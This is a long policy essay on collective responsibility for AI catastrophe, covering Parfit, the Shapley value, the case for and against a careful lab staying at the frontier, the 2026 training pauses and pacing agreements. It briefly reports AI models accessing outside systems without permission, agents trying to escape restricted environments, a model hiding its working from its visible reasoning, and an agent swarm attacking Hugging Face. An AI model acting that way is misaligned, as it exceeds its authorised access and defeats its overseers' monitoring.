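If a small chance of tipping the outcome cannot explain every case, the explanation must rely more on Parfit's claim about sets of acts. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what makes someone part of the harmful group. Someone whose act made no difference can say that it was therefore not among the acts that did the harm. Parfit wrote further principles to settle who is in the group, but he admitted in 1986 that they excluded the acts he wanted to include.

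Nefsky considers an answer from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, which separates being accountable for a harm from being at fault for it. Kutz holds that people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project. For example, two people go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it. The person who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but because the picnic was his too, he may owe the gardener an apology or some compensation.

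Kutz's account fits partners better than rivals. Companies racing to build superintelligence don't intend to do their parts in a common project, so the harm would be what Kutz calls unstructured, like the environmental damage many drivers cause. Nefsky suggests the account could be extended, because people who share no harmful project may still be able to join an effort to prevent the harm. But she doubts that this gives anyone a reason to join if joining achieves nothing.

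Nefsky (2023) develops that doubt in a later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, using another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand other people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will share it equally among the men. One pint gives each man about a drop. Nefsky argues that telling someone to pour in order to "do your part" assumes that pouring helps, which is what the person doubts. And if doing one's part only means expressing concern, holding up a supportive banner would do as well as giving the water. A company that publishes a warning about the race while running in it at full speed has likewise only expressed concern.

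Nefsky holds that an act can make progress towards a better outcome without deciding it. This fits how people talk about voting and giving, and it would mean that a company could help even if its safeguard turned out not to be decisive. But it is hard to say what the help consists of when the outcome would have been the same without it.

### Dividing a joint result

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result in 1953. The Shapley value imagines the actors joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages this over every possible order. If N is the set of all n actors, and v(S) is what a group S achieves by itself, the share of actor i is

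the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of actors in S and an exclamation mark means a factorial, so that 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to them.

Return to the three firms and the safeguard that averts a catastrophe if at least two adopt it. Call the firms A, B and C, and count the averted catastrophe as 1. This time all three adopt. A firm that joins first adds nothing, the second brings the total to two and adds 1, and the third again adds nothing. There are six possible orders:

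| Order of joining | Firm that adds 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each firm is decisive in two of the six orders in which the firms could act, so its Shapley value is one third. Its counterfactual contribution is zero, because the other two firms would have averted the catastrophe without it.

Now suppose only A and B can adopt the safeguard, and both do. If either had refused, the catastrophe would have happened, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 1. These contributions add up to 2, although A and B averted only one catastrophe. The Shapley value is one half for each.

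A firm should use the counterfactual measure to decide what to do next. If A and B have reliably adopted the safeguard, C can do more good elsewhere, and the third of the credit it would get for joining them is no reason to duplicate their work. Using the Shapley value would repeat the mistake about the miners because, like equal shares, it credits the unneeded fifth rescuer with 20 lives and the indispensable fourth with only 25. Kagan makes a related objection to dividing a harm equally among those who contributed to it, since a person's share doesn't measure what his own act changed.

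However, C should be sure that it is unneeded. If each firm's safeguard has an independent 10% chance of failing, two adopters avert the catastrophe 81% of the time and three do so about 97%. Before anyone knows which safeguards will fail, C's adoption therefore raises the chance of averting the catastrophe by about 16 percentage points. If all three safeguards then work, it will look afterwards as if C contributed nothing.

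The Shapley value is the better measure of who deserves credit. The shares always add up to the whole result, interchangeable actors get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. It can also divide a risk. In the invented example from the beginning, the rivals' systems carried a 10% risk, a newcomer's carried 5%, and the total was 13%. The newcomer adds 5 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4 points. The rivals add 10 or 8, so their share is 9 points. Because each share averages both orders, neither side can shrink its share by insisting on being counted last.

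But somebody has to decide who counts as an actor. If the three firms' safeguard also needs a regulator's approval to work, the regulator's share is one half and each firm's falls from one third to one sixth, although the firms have done the same thing. The calculation also leaves out motives and costs. A firm that adopted the safeguard at great expense gets the same share as one that adopted it under a court order, though most people would not praise them equally.

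### Asbestos and the "but for" test

Courts have had to divide blame in practice. In negligence law, the usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This test caused trouble when several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease, so each employer could argue that the worker had not proved his case against it, and all of them would have escaped liability.

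In 2002, in Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dropped the "but for" test for workers with mesothelioma who could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. A worker could win by proving that an employer had materially increased his risk of getting the disease. Four years later, in Barker v Corus, the same court ruled that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Parliament reversed that ruling for mesothelioma within months. Any liable employer now has to pay the whole sum if the victim asks, and can then seek contributions from the others.

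The difference matters when some of the wrongdoers cannot pay. Suppose a worker with £200,000 in damages spent ten years with one employer, six with another and four with a third, with equal exposure each year. If the first two are bankrupt and each employer owes only its share, he gets £40,000 from the third. Under joint liability, the third employer must pay him the full £200,000.

The asbestos cases differ from the case of the two superintelligences because the courts did not know which exposure had caused the cancer, whereas either superintelligence would certainly have been enough. In a closer parallel, where two negligently started fires merged and burned down a property, American courts have held a defendant liable even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. In both kinds of case, a defendant must normally have breached a duty of care, so the law would not treat a careful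 developer like a careless one merely because both were in the race. No court would be left to award damages after an extinction, so liability could at most punish companies for smaller disasters and deter them from running risks.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

A company that excuses itself by saying a rival would build the system anyway is predicting consequences, and such predictions can matter morally. Parfit imagines a person who can save either J's life or K's arm, and who knows that somebody else will certainly save J if he does not. He should save K's arm. In the same way, if a rival would build an equally dangerous system at the same time, the company would not make anyone safer by abstaining.

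Even if someone else would build superintelligence anyway, a company's withdrawal can still reduce the risk, because a rival may take over only part of the work, or do it later or more carefully. Displacement is when a rival takes over work that a company gives up, which cancels part of the effect of giving it up. Suppose a company's withdrawal removes 4 percentage points from the total risk, and its rivals add back 3 points by hiring its staff and serving its customers. The total risk is still 1 percentage point lower than if the company had stayed.

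The excuse that stopping would change nothing works only for a company whose rival would carry on alone. If two companies each sincerely say they would stop if the other did, and each can see what the other does, then either could end the race by stopping first, so neither can use that excuse.

Parfit also describes a case in which the excuse succeeds completely. X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life, but only by an act that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do it, and that X alone is to blame for the death. Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him, and Y's act saves someone else. A company that claims to be in Y's position would have to show that its rivals had already made the disaster unavoidable, that it would not have built superintelligence otherwise,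 and that building it does great good. A company that would have built it anyway is more like the second gunman.

When the prediction is true, it may limit what is morally required. In another paper, Budolfson defends the familiar idea that nobody is required to make a sacrifice they know would be futile. If withdrawing would ruin a company and protect nobody, this idea suggests that the company has no duty to withdraw for the sake of the outcome.

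A company's responsibility for its own conduct is a separate question from whether it could have changed the outcome. Budolfson notes that, on a rights-based view, a person who joins a group assault wrongs the victim even if the outcome would have been the same without him. A company that exposes people to a risk of death without their consent may wrong them in the same way, and predicting that a rival would have exposed them too is no substitute for their consent. The prediction also does not excuse leaving out a safeguard the company could afford, concealing the danger, or opposing rules that would stop the rival as well.

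## Whether a cautious company should build at the frontier or stop

Anthropic builds frontier models while some of its own staff warn that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its leaders argue that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier than without one. Some opponents think Anthropic and everyone else should stop, and others doubt the warnings are sincere. Much of the disagreement is about how rivals' systems would change if a careful company left. The four-developer example can show how large that effect would have to be to justify building.

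### The case for staying

Dario Amodei starts from the fact that many organisations can build powerful AI. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company.

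Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". Part of it works through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, but he calls the practice only "X", so outsiders can't check the claim. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise X to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

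A company at the frontier can also study the newest models. Anthropic's safety policy gives the loss of this research as a reason not to pause alone. And politicians and competitors listen to commercially important companies. When Amodei published his ideas for legislation on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders responded with their own proposal within hours, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

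Amodei opposes a general halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because people would lose its benefits, and because he believes safe AI is possible. His belief that safe AI is possible bears directly on whether a single company should leave. The other two reasons matter much less, because if Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still compete with China's developers and offer most of the same benefits.

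Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. In January Amodei agreed with Demis Hassabis about a pause that all their competitors joined, and named enforcement as the obstacle. In November he called stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. He may have meant only a pause that China ignored, which is how Zvi reads him. If he would refuse even a universal pause, his case relies heavily on his belief that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, and Zvi finds no explanation for that belief.

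### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that care can make the danger small. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for careful builders, and Hindustan Times summarises their view as saying that such a powerful system would inevitably lead to doom. Careful testing would not help if a model's real aim shows only once the model is powerful, as Soares's comparison with human appetite suggests.

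If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful company that succeeds in building superintelligence kills everyone, and nothing it has taught its rivals can make up for that. But quitting would not save anyone either if a rival succeeded later. On their view, a company that stopped could do good mainly by gaining time and helping to persuade governments to stop everyone else.

Jacob Coxon's argument needs only a weaker premise. Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pre-training research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, though not fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

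In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish translation, Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, explains why he thinks people keep building something they fear. He says that many at OpenAI have not fully taken in the danger, and that people at Anthropic understand it well but feel they have to get there first because they believe nobody else would act responsibly. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The two disagree about what the company is doing, but each could be accurately describing part of it.

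Coxon thinks that anyone who chooses to race in order to align AI in time should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He asks researchers whether they really want to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether "it's happening anyway" is a good enough reason to keep their heads down. Any company can give that reason, and every company can believe it is the careful one. Suppose that four developers each have a 5% risk, and that each estimates the others' risk correctly but believes its own is 1%. Each calculates a total risk of 15.1%, when the total is really 18.5%.

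He wants people inside the companies to demand different conditions instead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he has in mind formal agreements between rivals to slow down, or a temporary ban on some capability improvements. He is hopeful about such agreements among American companies, because the summer's accidents made them easier to reach, but less hopeful about preventing a global race.

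Coxon's evidence against Anthropic is weaker than his language suggests. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared what comes next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead. If he is right about that, Anthropic's staff may overestimate how badly rivals would behave without them, and the case for staying depends on that estimate.

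### The suspicion of self-interest

Some critics think the warnings mainly serve the companies that issue them. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* recounts that David Sacks was already accusing Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win favourable rules. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should set safety standards "for the entire world". In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that regulation for companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out.

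They have some evidence. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise what the bill said about federal law overriding state law. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower pace would help the leading companies financially, since each new model costs more than the last and investors could see a clearer path to profit. Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion eleven days before Amodei's November essay.

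The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators over many years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and people largely distrust the industry. Amodei also wants the new rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would bear the costs. But he leaves the exact cutoff to regulators, so smaller companies cannot yet tell whether they would be exempt. The critics have interests of their own. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who opposes a slowdown, sells chips to those companies.

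Coxon's conduct is hard to explain as marketing. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, although he still has shares in OpenAI. He also says that senior people express more fear in private than to the press, whereas a publicity campaign would require the opposite.

Sacks also argues that a company that wants to slow down can do so without anyone's permission. That is true of a company acting alone, but Amodei replies that competitors who agreed to slow down together would need a waiver, because the authorities might treat their agreement as illegal collusion.

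In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026), who also rejects Yudkowsky's thesis, describes the companies' worry as sincere but "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". If so, their motives distort some judgements more than others. A company can admit that AI in general is dangerous and still attract customers, but it can hardly go on building its own systems after admitting that they are too dangerous to build. Outsiders should therefore trust its estimate of the risk from its own systems least.

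### The break-even point

Suppose that a careful company carries a 1% risk and each of its three rivals carries 5%, all independent and all invented. If the company stays, the total is 15.1%. If it leaves and the rivals carry on unchanged, the total is 14.3%. Leaving is therefore worse only if it makes the rivals more dangerous. Write c for the company's own risk and r for each rival's risk after the company has gone. The two totals are equal when

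(1 − r)³ = (1 − c) × 0.95³

and so r = 1 − 0.95 × ∛(1 − c)

With c at 1%, r is about 5.3%, so leaving would be a mistake if it raised the risk at each rival by a third of a percentage point. That is a small rise, and supporters of staying could reasonably think that a company's influence on three larger risks matters more than the small risk it adds. But this argument depends on the company being right about its own risk.

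| Company's own risk | Total if it stays | Leaving is worse only if each rival's risk rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 15.1% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 16.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 22.8% | 8.3% |

If the company is no safer than its rivals, staying lowers the total risk only if its exit would raise each rival's risk by more than about 1.6 points, roughly five times the rise needed if its own risk were 1%. A much smaller error in estimating the company's own risk can also change the answer. If its exit would raise each rival's risk to 5.5%, the total risk without the company would be 15.6%. Staying would then do good if the company's own risk is 1% and harm if it is 2%. The dividing line is about 1.6%, and nobody can measure the risk from a future superintelligence that precisely.

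An honest company would also allow for the chance that its methods don't work at all. Suppose it is 90% sure that its risk is 1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the problem and its risk is 20%. Its average risk is then 2.9%, mostly from the unlikely case, and the break-even point for each rival rises to 5.9%. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic, which has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, is "not clearly on track to" find one. That makes it hard for Anthropic to ignore the unlikely case.

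### What would change at the rivals

The rivals' 5% already includes the good and bad effects of the careful company staying. Suppose its competition adds half a percentage point to each rival's risk and its safety work takes off a full point. Without the company, each rival would be at 5.5%, so it should stay. If its safety work takes off only 0.6 points, each rival would be at 5.1% without the company, the total risk would be 14.5%, and the company should leave. Its safety work is useful in both cases, but in the second it doesn't make up for the competition and the company's own risk.

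Amodei accepts a "real tension" between two effects of leading. He thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence draws others into the same race, and that even the standard of safety at the "top" is far too low. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can influence the others from second place. If so, Anthropic might keep much of its influence while doing less to set the pace. In Gan's model, the other two laboratories reduced their research when one slowed down, which gives some support to the idea that one company's restraint spreads. If a rival's risk fell below 5% after the careful company left, leaving would be better however small the company's own risk was.

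Displacement, however, would reduce the benefit of leaving. Rivals could hire the company's researchers, rent its computers and serve its customers, or a new developer could take its place. If a newcomer with a 5% risk replaced the careful company, the total risk would rise to 18.5%. A 20% chance of such a replacement would be enough to cancel the benefit of leaving, even if the existing rivals did not change. The cost of computing power makes a new competitor less likely, but it also makes the departing company's computers more valuable to its rivals. A company that wanted to leave responsibly would therefore have to decide who got them.

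Whether safety research needs frontier models depends partly on what newer models can do. Hindustan Times describes a test in which models had to answer a question without working through it in their visible reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but the later GPT-6 Astra filled its reasoning with unrelated text and still gave the right answer. Researchers with only the older model would have overestimated how much they could learn by reading a model's reasoning.

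Researchers can study frontier models without working for a company that builds them. METR and Redwood Research, neither of which is a frontier developer, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In its study of automated alignment researchers, Anthropic tested methods mostly on small models, although the agents that did the research ran on a frontier model. A company that stopped building could still buy or negotiate access to frontier models, but it would depend on its former rivals. They could refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's access in 2025, and they might never show outsiders the models that worry them most.

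Nobody knows whether a public halt would move governments. Coxon's resignation is some evidence of what one person can do. Fortune (2026) reports that his post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. It suggests that the public was more ready to listen this time, since Coxon's argument was much the same as Leike's. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes how Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. Donald Trump responded that only China would gain from slowing down. Coxon's influence cannot be separated from that of the summer's accidents. *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* (Indulgexpress) reports that he acknowledged his leaving would not slow the race.

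A leading company that gave up its business would send a much more expensive signal. Officials might conclude that the danger was real, or they might give its contracts to a competitor. Suppose that a halt would raise each rival's risk to 6% through displacement, for a total of 16.9%, but might also lead governments to impose rules that cut each rival's risk to 2%, for a total of 5.9%. The halt would then be better than staying if the chance of such rules was more than about one in six. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that a halt could be worth attempting even if it would probably fail. But a company that stayed could lobby for the same rules, so only the extra chance that a halt creates should count in favour of halting.

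### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wrote in a post of 31 August that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for several weeks.

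OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI acted because of the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the highest cyberattack danger level in its safety policy. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced this on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it still released Astra in September.

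Around 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and found flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI repaired them and resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards that METR and Redwood found in a separate review, but neither organisation had verified the repairs by late October.

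In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a model protects its would-be users and the people they would have used it against. It does less to prevent loss of control, because the model still exists inside the company.

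Other developers kept releasing or announcing models while OpenAI held one back. Freedom Bunker, a weak source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Neither report suggests that OpenAI's delay led either company to speed up, and the companies may well have planned these releases long before.

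Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until January. The delay was at least six weeks, the longest of the three training pauses whose length is known, and the only one of the three for which the company said there had been no accident. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models customers already had.

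Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day he announced the delay, although a broker had also begun recommending them that day and they had joined a major index. Training had not restarted by early December, and UA.News' account of OpenAI's response mentions no matching delay.

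The pauses show that a company can stop important work for a few weeks, use the time well and stay in business. During its September pause, OpenAI found faults that it might otherwise have missed. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes even a short pause impossible. It is much weaker evidence about leaving the frontier, because everyone expected OpenAI and Anthropic to come back. Their researchers had little reason to look for other jobs and their customers had little reason to switch, so the displacement that would follow a real exit had hardly begun.

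The pauses were also too short for outsiders to detect an effect on the race. Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points a year. At that rate, models gain less than half a point in eleven days and about 1.6 points in six weeks, while the best models from four American developers were already 4.3 points apart that spring. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks' progress, because it continued smaller-scale research.

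Rivals also had little chance to respond in kind. Anthropic had meant to start training in November but announced its delay only on the 30th. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, so competitors could see them as repairs to OpenAI's own security that required nothing from anyone else. Even if rivals had slowed down that autumn, the accidents, Coxon's resignation or political pressure could also have been the reason. A longer delay would be more informative, but UA.News cites an estimate that if Anthropic's delay continued beyond January, the effects might not show until the second half of 2027.

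## Arrangements that make one company's restraint count

When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, none of its rivals had promised anything in return. An arrangement between developers can change the problem a single company faces if it binds enough of them, lets each one verify that the others comply, and leaves any developer that breaks the terms worse off than if it had complied.

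A rule can substantially reduce the total risk without covering every developer. Suppose the four developers each pose an independent 5% risk, and a rule lowers that to 1% for each developer it covers. The total risk falls from 18.5% to 3.9% if the rule covers all four, to 7.8% if one stays outside, and to 11.5% if two do. But if a lone outsider uses the others' restraint to race ahead, and its own risk doubles to 10%, the total is 12.7%. These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.

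The other two tests depend on each other. In the first payoff table, a company whose rival holds back gets 72 by racing and 50 by holding back, so it gains 22 by cheating. A penalty deters cheating if it is larger than that gain divided by the chance of being caught. A penalty of 25 is therefore enough if inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, but it has to be more than 220 if they catch only one in ten.

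### "We will if they will"

The simplest arrangement is a conditional promise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes one from OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides which projects meet that description, so no rival can base its plans on the promise. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if they all have strong safeguards has the same weakness.

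If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep racing forever without breaking their promises. They need to agree on a starting date, or one of them has to go first.

A starting date doesn't help much if neither company can check what the other is doing. In the second payoff table, a company does better by holding back only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival is holding back too. Suppose it begins at 50%, and the rival then releases nothing for three months. A rival that had slowed down would always be quiet, but one that was racing in secret would also be quiet 80% of the time. The silence therefore raises the company's confidence only to 56%, and it keeps racing, even if the rival has in fact slowed down. If instead an outside evaluator who detects secret racing 90% of the time reports finding none, the company's confidence rises from 50% to 91% and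 it slows down. Fudenberg and Koh make the same point about a race that goes on over time in their result on hidden progress.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that predates the current dispute, describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. In the first, pausing is voluntary and backed only by public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests all their models, and everyone pauses if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A shared auditor helps developers see what their rivals are doing, but only the legal version penalizes developers that break their commitments and covers those that would rather not join.

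### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a sequence for pacing AI development that starts with one company and extends to the world. By pacing, Amodei means slowing capability development enough for safety work to keep up, not halting it. He had come to think that AI was improving drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, and that an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

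First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to what they can verify.

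Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" without naming a policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither response endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis as a supporter.

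The first step is the right one for a company to take alone, because it slows the company relatively little and gives rivals a reason to believe its later promises. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Zvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, in order to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see the most valuable training methods may be unable to tell whether a company is racing.

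It is also difficult to make evaluators independent of the companies they assess. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to the state. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The payment to Accenture is more worrying because an evaluator has a reason to be lenient with a client that pays it $200 million a year. OpenAI would have more reason to trust a report on Anthropic if neither company had chosen or paid the people who wrote it.

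### Why companies ask for relief from competition law

American competition law treats an agreement between rivals to produce less as a serious offence, because that is how cartels raise prices. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a joint promise to slow capability development could count under the Sherman Act as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm adds that the exemption for joint research gives only partial protection, and that the companies might also face private lawsuits and claims that they neglected their duties to shareholders.

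Earlier in 2026, before Amodei's essay, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competition law might prevent it. A company can delay its own model without legal risk, as Anthropic has done, but it faces that risk when it makes the delay depend on a rival also delaying, which is what would make the delay worthwhile.

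Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative expects a cartel that would favour Anthropic over newer firms. Gan's model of three laboratories suggests why the suspicion is hard to dismiss. The pace that maximises the laboratories' joint profits in the model is also far safer than the pace of an open race, so an honest safety agreement and a profitable cartel could contain the same terms. Since motive is then a poor way to tell them apart, an exemption could instead cover only specified limits on training and research, exclude agreements on prices and customers, and require the companies to publish what they agree.

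A law that slows every developer would remove the need for a waiver, because it would not depend on an agreement between companies. The American Conservative quotes Amodei's view that regulation is the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

### Asking the government to act

More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman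 says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

The statement did not call for an immediate pause, and it bound nobody. Its main value is as evidence about the companies' strategic situation. A company has less reason to slow down if it believes its rivals will race regardless, but senior people at four of the companies asked for the means to stop together.

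OpenAI went further on 9 September and called for mandatory national safety rules. In November, Amodei described what he wanted in such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block an unsafe model, and embedded evaluators. It also lists safety thresholds that a company must meet before proceeding and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

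In principle, this would pass all three tests inside the United States, but much would depend on measurement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, since a data centre training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. That objection is weaker for an evaluator inside the company, who could read the records of what the models were doing.

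AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a ceiling on risk enforced by outside assessors as the ideal, but accepts that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do competently. The ceiling could be, for example, an existential risk of less than 1% a month for each company. A company just under that limit would run a risk of about 11% a year, and if four such companies' risks were independent, their combined risk would be about 38% a year. A ceiling for each company therefore has to allow for the number of companies.

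Congress has not passed any of this. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes safety experts who think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as Actualno.com's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes. This may improve the chances of a law, but President Trump has dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express.

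### The accord and the laws already in force

The arrangements that exist so far do badly on at least one of the tests.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | Embarrassment |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large frontier developers | State officials, mainly from documents and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
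| European Union rules | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission, which can test models itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or loss of the market |

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for the measures to become law later.

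The accord sets no limit on pace, so all six signatories could keep their word and still develop AI as fast as before. No Chinese developer signed it. The US government has since added a coordinating body but no enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump announced this body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October, and that it has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

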